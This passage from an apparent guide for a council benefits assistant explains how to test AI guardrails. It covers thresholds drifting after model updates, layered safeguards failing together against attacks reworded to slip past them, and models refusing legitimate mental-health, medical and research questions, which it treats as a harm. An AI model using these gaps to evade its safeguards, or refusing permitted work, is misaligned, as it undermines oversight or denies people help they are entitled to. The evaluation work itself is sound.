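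The effect of language on the scores would be hard to predict. Seventeen of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but Llama Guard 4 fell from 69.1% in English to 57.4% in Chinese. These results don't show how well the guards would work in Polish.

The error rates in *TRACE* may not match those in a real service, because many of its unsafe prompts disguise a harmful request, which claimants would seldom do. Some guards may also have been trained on similar material. One of them, Octopus, was trained on the collection that supplied the unsafe prompts. Górski and colleagues dropped a public Polish benchmark from their own work after finding that 899 of its 900 items were in their training data.

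Labels are another source of error. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, reports that a notable share of the model's apparent false blocks were prompts that arguably deserved blocking, including some about covert poisoning and planned theft. The paper concludes that the model's real false-block rate is lower than its benchmark result. That may be true, but wrong labels can also hide mistakes, so a fair check would relabel a random sample of all the items. Labels that come from a guard classifier can overstate harm, as the classifier in the Korean fine-tuning experiment probably did.

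People also disagree about how to label texts. Wróbel and colleagues collected seven or eight ratings for each text and counted it as harmful in a category if at least 60% of the raters did. A different cut-off would have changed the measured error rates, even with the same guard.

### From test prompts to real users

A threshold that meets its target on tidy test prompts can miss it on the messages people send. The most detailed evidence comes from detectors that use the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. A deployer can use these detectors only if it runs the model itself or the provider shares those numbers.

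In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors and one simpler method on four small open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset also used for fine-tuning, then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model exceeded the 5% target.

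Chance could push the rate up to about 9% in a sample of 200, but most of the combinations exceeded that. MTK came closer to the target when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample of real prompts, so sample size was not the cause either.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-block rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, it had caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, while flagging almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. With the corrected threshold, it caught 57.0%. A deployer that expected the first test's detection rate together with the target false-block rate would have been wrong, because neither threshold achieved both.

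Detection rates also varied widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3, the corrected detector caught 95.6% of one kind and 0.2% of another. Its AUROC for the second kind was still 0.918. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It measures how well a guard ranks items across all thresholds, so a guard can have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing at the threshold its owner uses. When the researchers tightened the limit on false blocks to 1%, none of the detectors that read internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

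The problem extends beyond this experiment's research detectors and its models from 2023 and 2024. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for several monitors, including Llama Guard 3, which reads only text. Each threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one collection of real conversations. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Even real prompts from another service are therefore an imperfect substitute for the council's own messages.

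### After the model changes

A threshold that works for current traffic can also stop working when the provider updates the model. Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, are especially at risk because an update changes that activity.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probes or their thresholds. The false-block rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and the largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate fell by at least half in one case, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

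AUROC did not reveal the problem, since it never changed by more than 0.0058. It measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, that ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts reach the threshold.

The count of 10 in 18 probably overstates the risk to a running service. Eight of the 10 came from a group of nine cases in which nearly every update turned a raw model into one trained to follow instructions, a change a deployer would rarely make to a live system. In the other nine cases, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the false-block rate at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not fully explain the gap.

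The repair takes little work and needs no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold from the prompts' scores. In the first nine cases, this brought the false-block rate back to within about 2% of its target, so a target of 1% gave between 0.98% and 1.02%. But the new threshold did not always restore detection. After the update that caused the largest rise, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

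Fine-tuning can have the same effect as an update. In a smaller experiment on one model, Shire and Kim found that training on general instructions changed the false-block rate much less than training on safety examples. A deployer that adds refusals to its training data to protect the model should therefore recheck any probe that reads the model.

A guard's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text, even if the guard reads only the text and not the model's internals. In *TRACE*, ShieldGemma 9B scored 62.0% on answers from Qwen models and 51.2% on answers from Gemma models, while YuFeng-XGuard's two scores were within two points of each other. The council should therefore retest its output filter when it changes the main model, even if the filter stays the same.

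Changing the guard itself calls for a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when software should offer a user help. That is a different task from guarding, but it uses a threshold in the same way. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold among the models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold.

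### What a usable test report states

A supplier might tell the council that its guard has an F1 score of 0.91. The council could not use this score to work out how many claimants the guard would block, because it combines false blocks with missed attacks and depends on the mix of messages in the test. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-block rate on realistic traffic, the data used to set the threshold, and the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated limit on false blocks.

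For the council, a usable report on one guard might contain these entries. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 4 of the council's message policy, including its exceptions. Two benefits officers labelled each message, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Guard and threshold | Name and version of the guard. It blocks at 0.7, a threshold that the council chose using a different set of messages. |
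| Permitted messages | 5,000 real messages from the past three months, of which 600 were in Polish |
| Forbidden messages | 400 messages from staff and outside testers, sorted by type and language |
| False blocks | 90 of 5,000, or 1.8% (1.5% to 2.2%). In Polish, 21 of 600, or 3.5% (2.3% to 5.3%). |
| Misses | 40 of 400, or 10% (7% to 13%). For threats of violence, 0 of 30 (below about 10%). |
| Expected precision | About 5%, if one message in 1,000 is forbidden |
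| Next test | After any change to the model, guard, policy or languages, and otherwise every three months |

This covers only one guard, so the council would have to test the whole system to learn how its layers perform together. The counts matter as much as the percentages. A guard that caught all 30 threats of violence in a test would have a miss rate of 0%, but it could still miss almost one threat in ten in use.

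## What several layers achieve together

Most deployers use several layers, and a forbidden message does harm only if it passes all of them. The council's assistant might have an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter. The usual argument for adding layers multiplies their miss rates. If the layers miss shares m₁, m₂ and so on of the forbidden messages, and they fail independently, then

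share that passes every layer = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

When layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together shrinks quickly as more are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%, which is worse than the single safeguard's 1%. The paper covers methods for making the model itself safe, but the same arithmetic applies to a deployer's guardrails.

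The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented figures. The model refuses 60% of a certain kind of manipulative request, the input filter stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. The share that gets through all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. The book warns that multiplying the rates this way gives the wrong result when layers have the same weakness.

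### Correcting for shared failure

For two layers that check the same messages, an exact formula allows for shared failure:

share that passes both = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if both always miss the same messages. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses, in which case the pair's combined miss rate is lower than the product of their individual miss rates.

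Suppose each layer misses 10% of forbidden messages. Then m₁m₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If φ is 0, 1% of forbidden messages pass both layers. If φ is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 55 out of 1,000 forbidden messages get through instead of 10. The second layer then misses 55% of the messages that got past the first, even though it misses only 10% of all forbidden messages. It still cuts the number that get through from 100 to 55.

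### Why layers fail together

Two layers can miss the same messages even if they have nothing in common, because some messages are hard for any check to catch. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 forbidden messages are plainly worded and 100 are subtle. Two filters from unrelated companies each miss 2% of the plain messages and 82% of the subtle ones, which is 10% overall. Within each group, their misses are independent. Both filters miss fewer than one of the 900 plain messages (0.02² × 900) but about 67 of the 100 subtle ones (0.82² × 100). Together they let through about 6.8% of forbidden messages, rather than the 1% (10% × 10%) expected if their misses were independent across all messages.

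Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. The paper also cites a newer test of programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

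Layers are more likely to share errors when their models share an origin. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A deployer can easily end up pairing a model with a related guard classifier, since many guard classifiers are general models with some further training. Llama Guard, for example, is built on Llama.

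A guard can also share a weakness with the model it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* attributes much of the overlap in its title to wording, because both the model and the guards treated explicit language as a sign of harm. Adjusting one guard's internal activity along the direction that represented explicitness shifted its verdicts. Training guards on reworded requests reduced this weakness, but the guards then did somewhat worse on harmless text. Most of this work used a single protected model, but it suggests that the council should measure a guard's miss rate only on the forbidden messages that its model would answer, since the guard adds nothing on the rest.

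Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models were judging sentences, which is a different task from guarding, and people often disagree about the answers. But a stack of guardrails also fails when every layer is wrong about the same message.

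### False blocks accumulate

In most stacks, any layer can block a message, so a permitted message has to pass all of them. If the layers have false-block rates f₁, f₂ and so on, and they make these errors independently, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If their errors are independent, two layers that each block 2% of permitted messages together block 3.96%, and five block 9.6%. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example, an input and an output guardrail together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The total is lower when layers wrongly block the same messages, because each blocked message counts only once.

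The service in the earlier example receives a million messages a month, 1,000 of them forbidden. Its guard, with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate, lets 100 forbidden messages through. If the council adds another guard with the same rates, and φ for their misses is 0.5, the new guard stops 45 more forbidden messages. If its false blocks are independent of the first guard's, it also blocks about 19,600 more permitted messages, or roughly 435 for every extra forbidden message it stops.

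A deployer can avoid much of this by letting the first layer refer messages to a second instead of blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then uses a weighted combination of their scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% for refusal. As with OpenAI's two-stage filter, the second stage never receives what the first does not flag, so the probe's threshold has to be low enough to send on many harmless messages too. The council could not expect the same refusal rate, because its policy would cover subjects that come up far more often than weapons.

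### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compares a complete stack of safeguards with predictions from its separate layers. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model: an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a method that runs slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. They set the adjustable thresholds to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. In the tests, software reworded 100 harmful requests to get past whichever safeguards were switched on. The researchers repeated the whole process three times.

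Without any safeguards, 74% of attempts produced a harmful answer. The guard classifier alone cut this to 3%, and the majority vote alone cut it to 65%. None of the other five safeguards made a detectable difference on its own. Because the guard accounted for nearly all of the reduction, the researchers also tested the stack without it.

| Measure | Predicted from separate layers | Complete stack |
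|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, six layers without the guard | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful answers, all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven layers | 60% | 83% |

The predicted 47% is the share of attempts in which the same request got past all six layers when each was tested alone. It therefore already accounts for overlap between layers, but it was still too low. Multiplying the six separate miss rates would have given about 14%, partly because each rate includes the model's own refusals, so the product counts them six times. The six layers together did better than the best single layer, which let through 65%, but the improvement was less than half of what the prediction implied. For all seven layers, the difference between 1.7% and 2.3% is too small to be meaningful with 300 attempts.

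The result for harmless prompts is worse. The predicted 60% is the share that at least one layer refused when tested alone. Independent refusals would have given 81%, so the layers' mistakes overlapped, which should have kept total refusals lower. But the complete stack refused 83 of 100 prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the system prompt changes how the model responds, the majority vote works on altered copies of the question, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. On another 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused all but two.

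These rates would not carry over to a benefits service. The study covered only single messages, and an automated grader decided which answers were harmful. The 100 harmless prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and the unprotected model already refused 8% of them. Vicuna-7B dates from 2023. A second old model, Llama-2-7b-chat, showed the same pattern for harmful answers, with 6.3% getting through six layers against a predicted 1.3%. Its false refusals could not be compared because it refused too many harmless prompts even without safeguards.

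Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the layers to fail together because they all surround the same model, but could not confirm this. They ran the same test twice without safeguards, and the two lists of successful requests had a correlation of 0.62. Excluding the guard, pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so two safeguards agreed about as much as two runs with none. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association by one estimate, but only 34% on Llama-2. The rest could come from the shared model, the choice of test requests or the grader. Separating these causes would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same.

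The guard's own result also depended on the test. When the researchers reworded the requests with a different program, the guard let through 19% instead of 3%, although that program made only about a thirtieth as many tries. A stack's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what was trying to get past it.

### Rules and models as action gates

Layers that work differently may make different mistakes. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* with five gates that screen the actions of AI agents. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five judged the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

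| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The figures for the two models imply a φ of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. Yang also expresses each pair as the number of independent layers that would give the same result. Any two models were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one model were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second model from another company made little difference. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek overlapped with the others about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

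A gate's accuracy alone did not predict how much it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every stack of three models already caught all the additional actions those rules blocked. Adding the original rules to three models caught another 17 to 28 forbidden actions, depending on the three, whereas adding a fourth model caught between 0 and 13.

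Those counts include referrals to a person as misses. One model referred 47 of the 560 forbidden actions for human review, and its miss rate was 9.8% with referrals counted as misses and 1.4% with them counted as catches. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. A council that counts referrals as catches therefore needs staff who read them before the action goes ahead.

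Yang found too few joint misses to establish whether rules and models fail independently. The data showed no detectable overlap but were also compatible with a substantial one. The cause of the overlap between models is just as uncertain, since difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of it, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals.

The rules also had an advantage because they came from Yang's own project, which had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third set, which they were not designed for, they missed 52.9% of forbidden actions. On a collection from another team, every gate missed most of the dangerous commands, and the rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

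### Choosing layers and testing the stack

The evidence favours combining different kinds of layer, provided each can detect the problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe inside the model and a classifier outside it produced less similar rankings of adversarial conversations than two outside classifiers did, and that the mixed pair stopped more harmful answers. They chose the mixed pair's weights using the same data they tested it on, but equal weights did almost as well.

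Making layers different from one another does little on its own. One of the text filters in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack used no model, which made it the most unlike the others, but it blocked none of the reworded requests aimed at Vicuna. Layers that look different may also miss the same inputs. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu typed in Latin letters, which input and output classifiers may both fail to interpret. The council would have the same problem if both of its filters worked poorly in Polish.

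Some failures can be stopped only by a particular kind of layer, however many others are in place. In Darapaneni and colleagues' invented figures, the model, input filter and output filter together stop none of the unauthorised document retrievals, while access control on each document stops 98% of them. This gives the council a good reason to spend money on document permissions and payment limits before adding another classifier.

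A formula cannot replace a test of the complete stack. The correction for two layers needs φ, which the council can learn only by running both layers on the same messages. It also assumes that each layer receives the same text, but in a real system one layer may alter the prompt before the next one receives it. Such interactions caused the 23 extra refusals in the seven-layer stack, and testing the layers separately could not have revealed them.

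The council could begin by testing two guards that each miss about 10% of forbidden messages on a set of 300. If the guards fail independently, about three messages should pass both. If their misses are correlated with a φ of 0.5, about 16 should, so even a test of this size would usually show the difference. To show that a stack misses fewer than one in 1,000, the council would need to test about 3,000 forbidden messages with no misses. It would also need to run permitted messages through the same stack, because the seven-layer system did worst on those.

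The council should record each layer's decision on every message, and how the model responds with all the layers switched off. On Llama-2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts (64%) but made almost no difference, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The block rate alone would have made the probe look like strong protection. If the council finds a layer like that, it can remove the layer and test again, which may reduce false blocks without letting more harm through. It would also need to repeat the test after changing the order of the layers, because each one may then receive different text.

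## Harms that guardrails themselves cause

Guardrails can harm people as well as protect them, so an impact assessment has to count those harms. A guardrail can block help for someone who needs it, make more mistakes with some groups than others, and expose private messages to more readers. It can also lead staff to check less carefully.

### Refusing people who need help

A claimant describing a violent partner they have left uses many of the same words as someone making a threat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the maker of a guard classifier, traces many false blocks to this overlap. If nearly every training example containing the word "suicide" is harmful, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of harm. The developers therefore paired each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic that differed only in purpose. In their own tests on seven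 benchmarks, the smaller version still blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

The model may also refuse without a guardrail, and the person asking probably can't tell which of the two caused the refusal. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts from collections on suicide and self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small model, failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with 9.5% to 18.9%, and most of the others almost always engaged. Replies that offered only a disclaimer or a referral counted as failures to engage.

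When the researchers told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models refused less often, but their replies were not reliably safer. An automated judge still found faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed. A protocol developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. It gave the model steps for acknowledging the disclosure, asking about immediate safety and connecting the person with support. The rates may differ in a real service because the posts were not written to a chatbot, but the council could use a similar protocol instead of blocking these messages.

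A guardrail with a protocol for users at risk would need to apply it to the right people. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a fast classifier that flags possible risk and a slower check that rules out false alarms, such as exaggeration or an account of past events. If the slower check confirms the risk, the system gives the model guidance for its reply. If a claimant wrote "these forms are killing me", the slower check would rule out the exaggeration as a false alarm, and the claimant would get help with the forms.

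Refusal rates for medical questions can vary sharply by subject. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mainly questions about psychiatric medicines and clinicians' requests about patient care. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on five of eight medical benchmarks. On a benchmark of rare diseases, it refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease. The paper could not fully explain the pattern, so a hospital would have to test the model on the kinds of questions it handles.

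Checks that deployers add themselves can also make a model refuse legitimate questions. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical assistant that checked medicines against the patient's condition before writing documents such as patient leaflets. When the developers extended this check to every task, the assistant's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because it began refusing educational questions that named drugs.

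A narrower rule can avoid some of these refusals. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for clinicians, refuses a message about doses only if it contains both a sign of a request and a sign of the hazard. It blocks a request for a newborn's dose but passes a note recording a dose already given. The rule made no mistakes on 21 test messages, but only 12 were meant to pass, so it could still wrongly block more than 20% of such messages.

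### Whether a refusal is the safe choice

Amer and colleagues argue that withholding information can be dangerous. An assessor who counts only the harm that answers might do assumes that refusals are harmless, but a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, such as advice for a tenant facing eviction. Telling users that a filter exists doesn't solve this, because they still can't see what it withheld.

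The theorem on perfect guards does not fully support this argument, because it does not show that anyone needs the permitted texts a guard blocks. Amer and colleagues present their examples only as possibilities. There is evidence that models often withhold harmless information in at least one field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 845 of 4,226 harmless prompts about biological research, or 20%. That count does not show whether the refusals delayed any research.

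The main reply is that a refusal may do little harm if it refers the user to a person who can help. On some subjects, that person is also likely to give safer advice. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examined help for people whose abusers use technology to monitor or control them. Changing a password normally improves security, but it can alert an abuser and put the victim in more danger. All five chatbots in the study, including two built for survivors, gave some advice that overlooked this kind of risk. A trained adviser could ask what the abuser can see before suggesting any change.

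Professionals tend to support such referrals, with conditions. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The practitioners broadly wanted chatbots to connect young people with human support. But the researchers warn that a refusal can become one more barrier for a young person who was already reluctant to ask for help.

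Whether a refusal that refers a user to other help is useful depends on whether the user can reach that help and is willing to use it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals about refusals and interviewed 16 of them. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT recommended professional help but later agreed with the recommendation. Another avoided a crisis line because they feared a loss of privacy and a visit from the police. On a scale where 4 is neutral, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and users 3.64. The sample was small, and the examples came mostly from people's complaints.

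The wording of a refusal matters too. Some users in the interviews felt shamed by blunt refusals and preferred messages that attributed the refusal to the system's limits. IBM's product guide, *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, lists the default message in its developer tool as "The input was rejected as inappropriate". A claimant who had just described abuse should never see that. *PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes a refusal in four parts: a clear but supportive refusal, a short calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a supportive closing. For the council, the referral would have to work when the claimant needs it, including outside office hours, such as when a landlord changes a tenant's locks on a Friday evening.

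### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for image generators on the same requests in standard American English and five other varieties. These are the results for NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service:

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
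|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities, almost three times as often as their standard versions. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught fewer of the harmful ones in most dialects. When the researchers added enough random typos to change the standard prompts by a similar amount, NSFW-T's false-block rate barely changed, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain its errors.

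When the team trained a classifier only on standard American English, its false-block rates for that variety and the other five differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal numbers of examples from all six varieties eliminated the gap, and even 1% of examples in dialect reduced it to about 0.1 points. However, a language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing, and native speakers did not check them, so the remedy may work less well on real messages.

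Words for a religion or another identity can also trigger a filter. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five commercial moderation services. On one partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Amazon's and OpenAI's services did much better across the whole dataset, wrongly flagging 7.2% and 5.6% of harmless statements. All five services may have changed since, but the result is a good reason for the council to test ordinary questions that mention religion, such as one about an appointment on a religious holiday.

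IBM states that its guardrails can detect harmful content only in English. If the council used only these guardrails, its Polish-speaking claimants would have no working filter for harmful content. Even a multilingual guard can work better in some languages than in others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), one guard flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% or more in other languages.

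Carelessly adding languages to a guardrail can cause false blocks. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only their harmful examples. The classifier then associated non-Latin scripts with harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Models that rarely refuse can still help speakers of some languages less than others. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English but 2% in Zulu, while newer models refused almost none in any language. But *TukaBench* (2026) found that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers to harmless prompts in African languages than in English. The council should therefore count such answers as well as refusals when it compares languages.

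### The privacy cost of checking

A guardrail has to read a message to check it. Deployers who use the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested send the text to another company, which returns scores. A council that runs its main model on its own computers but rents a filter could still send every claimant's message to an outside company.

Logs can then keep the text long after the conversation ends. The service in the earlier example blocks 20,880 messages a month, 19,980 of which break no rules. If it kept every blocked message for a year, its log would hold about 250,000. Many could be about violence, debt or self-harm, because those subjects are most likely to trigger the filter. A leak of this log could therefore be worse than a leak of ordinary enquiries.

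Testing a safeguard can require people to read private conversations too. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations about mental health. To estimate how often the system missed a suicide or self-harm risk, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600. Even if a sample of that size contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and lowering that limit would require reading more conversations. Asking for consent protects privacy, but it meant the study could not estimate missed risk among users who had not consented.

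People may also say less if they feel watched. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees told a chatbot that they felt more tired after a drink than when they were younger, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. The user then worried about what would happen to the information. A claimant with the same worry might leave out something that affects their entitlement.

The council can reduce these risks by running the guard on its own systems, or by masking personal details before it sends text elsewhere. For most messages, it could store only the guard's decision, its score and the rule it applied. It would still need to keep the full text of blocked messages long enough to hear a complaint, since nobody can review a block without seeing what the person wrote. Named staff could have access to that text until a fixed deletion date.

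### Checking less because a filter exists

A filter can make a service less safe if staff trust it too much. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), a British government guide, describes a fictional manager who uses an AI tool to score job applications. She is supposed to check the scores, but she accepts them because they seem plausible and she assumes her employer would not supply an unreliable tool. Benefits officers could similarly assume that an answer is reliable because it has passed a filter.

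Deployers may trust guardrails to catch harms that they mostly miss. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on 258 counselling transcripts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material as unsafe, but about 90% of those flags were for "specialized advice", which counsellors often have to give. It caught only 34% of the therapist replies that people had labelled harmful or inappropriate, while OpenAI's and Google's guards caught 9% and 3%. These guards were not designed to recognise bad counselling, but a clinic manager who saw frequent alerts might reasonably think they could.

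A filter can increase the number of wrong answers that reach claimants if it makes officers less careful. Suppose 200 of the council's draft answers are wrong and officers catch half of them, so 100 reach claimants. The council then adds a filter that stops a third of the wrong drafts before officers see them. If officers still catch half of the rest, about 67 reach claimants. But if they become less careful and catch only a fifth, about 107 do, more than without the filter.

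The evidence that people relax in this way is indirect. Amer and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and does not show that confidence caused the lower effort. The council could test its officers by adding known errors to the drafts they review, before and after it introduces the filter. If officers catch fewer errors afterwards, they may need more time or fewer drafts. Government Communications warns that disclaimers alone are unlikely to work, and that reviewers need enough time, expertise and authority to challenge the system.

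### What an assessor should measure

The assessor should measure false blocks for each group, the data that the checks store, and whether people have another way to get help after a block. For the council, this might involve the following tests, with invented results:

| What to measure | How the council could measure it | A result that needs action |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks by group | Run permitted messages in each language and dialect, and with different identity terms | The guard blocks 3.5% of messages in Polish and 1.6% in other languages |
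| Stored data | Follow a test message through every check, and list who receives it and how long they keep it | The filter's supplier keeps messages for a year after the council deletes them |
| Another way to get help | Have testers trigger a block at different times, then use the route that the system offers | Nobody answers the phone number after five o'clock |

The figures for Polish come from the same invented test report in which the guard blocked 1.8% of permitted messages overall. That overall rate alone would have hidden the difference. Small groups need enough test messages of their own, because a clean result on a few dozen is weak evidence.

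The council can test by group without recording each claimant's religion or ethnicity. Hartmann and colleagues used pairs of neutral sentences in which only the term for the group changed, so any difference in scores came from that term. The council could do the same with benefits questions and ask native speakers to write the versions in other languages and dialects.

An assessment also needs to estimate how many wrongly blocked people reach help another way, because a small share of failures can still affect many people. Take the service that wrongly blocks 19,980 messages a month, and suppose each message comes from a different person and nine in ten of those people reach an officer by phone. About 2,000 people a month would still get no help, and they may include those who can't safely make a call.

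## Who controls each layer and who answers for it

If the council finds that a guardrail blocks too many messages in Polish, it can fix the problem only if it controls that guardrail. How much it controls depends on how it obtains the model. Legal responsibility follows different rules, so a deployer can be responsible for a layer it cannot see or change.

### Three ways to obtain a model

If the council reaches the model through the provider's interface, each message goes to the provider's computers, which send back an answer. The council writes the system prompt and can add its own checks before and after that exchange. The provider keeps control of the model and any filters it runs with the model.

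On a cloud platform, a hosting company runs the model and offers filters that customers can adjust. For example, the council could relax the violence filter for claimants who write about abuse, but it could not retrain the classifier behind that filter. If the council downloaded the weights instead, it would run everything itself, and the only guardrails would be the ones it installed.

These are the usual arrangements, though suppliers differ:

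| Layer or task | Provider's interface | Cloud platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hidden; the deployer can change them only through a fine-tuning service | Usually the same | The deployer can read, tune and patch them |
| Supplier's filters | The deployer sees only their effects | The deployer chooses settings but cannot inspect the classifier | None |
| Prompt, documents, deployer's own checks | The deployer controls them | The deployer controls them | The deployer controls them |
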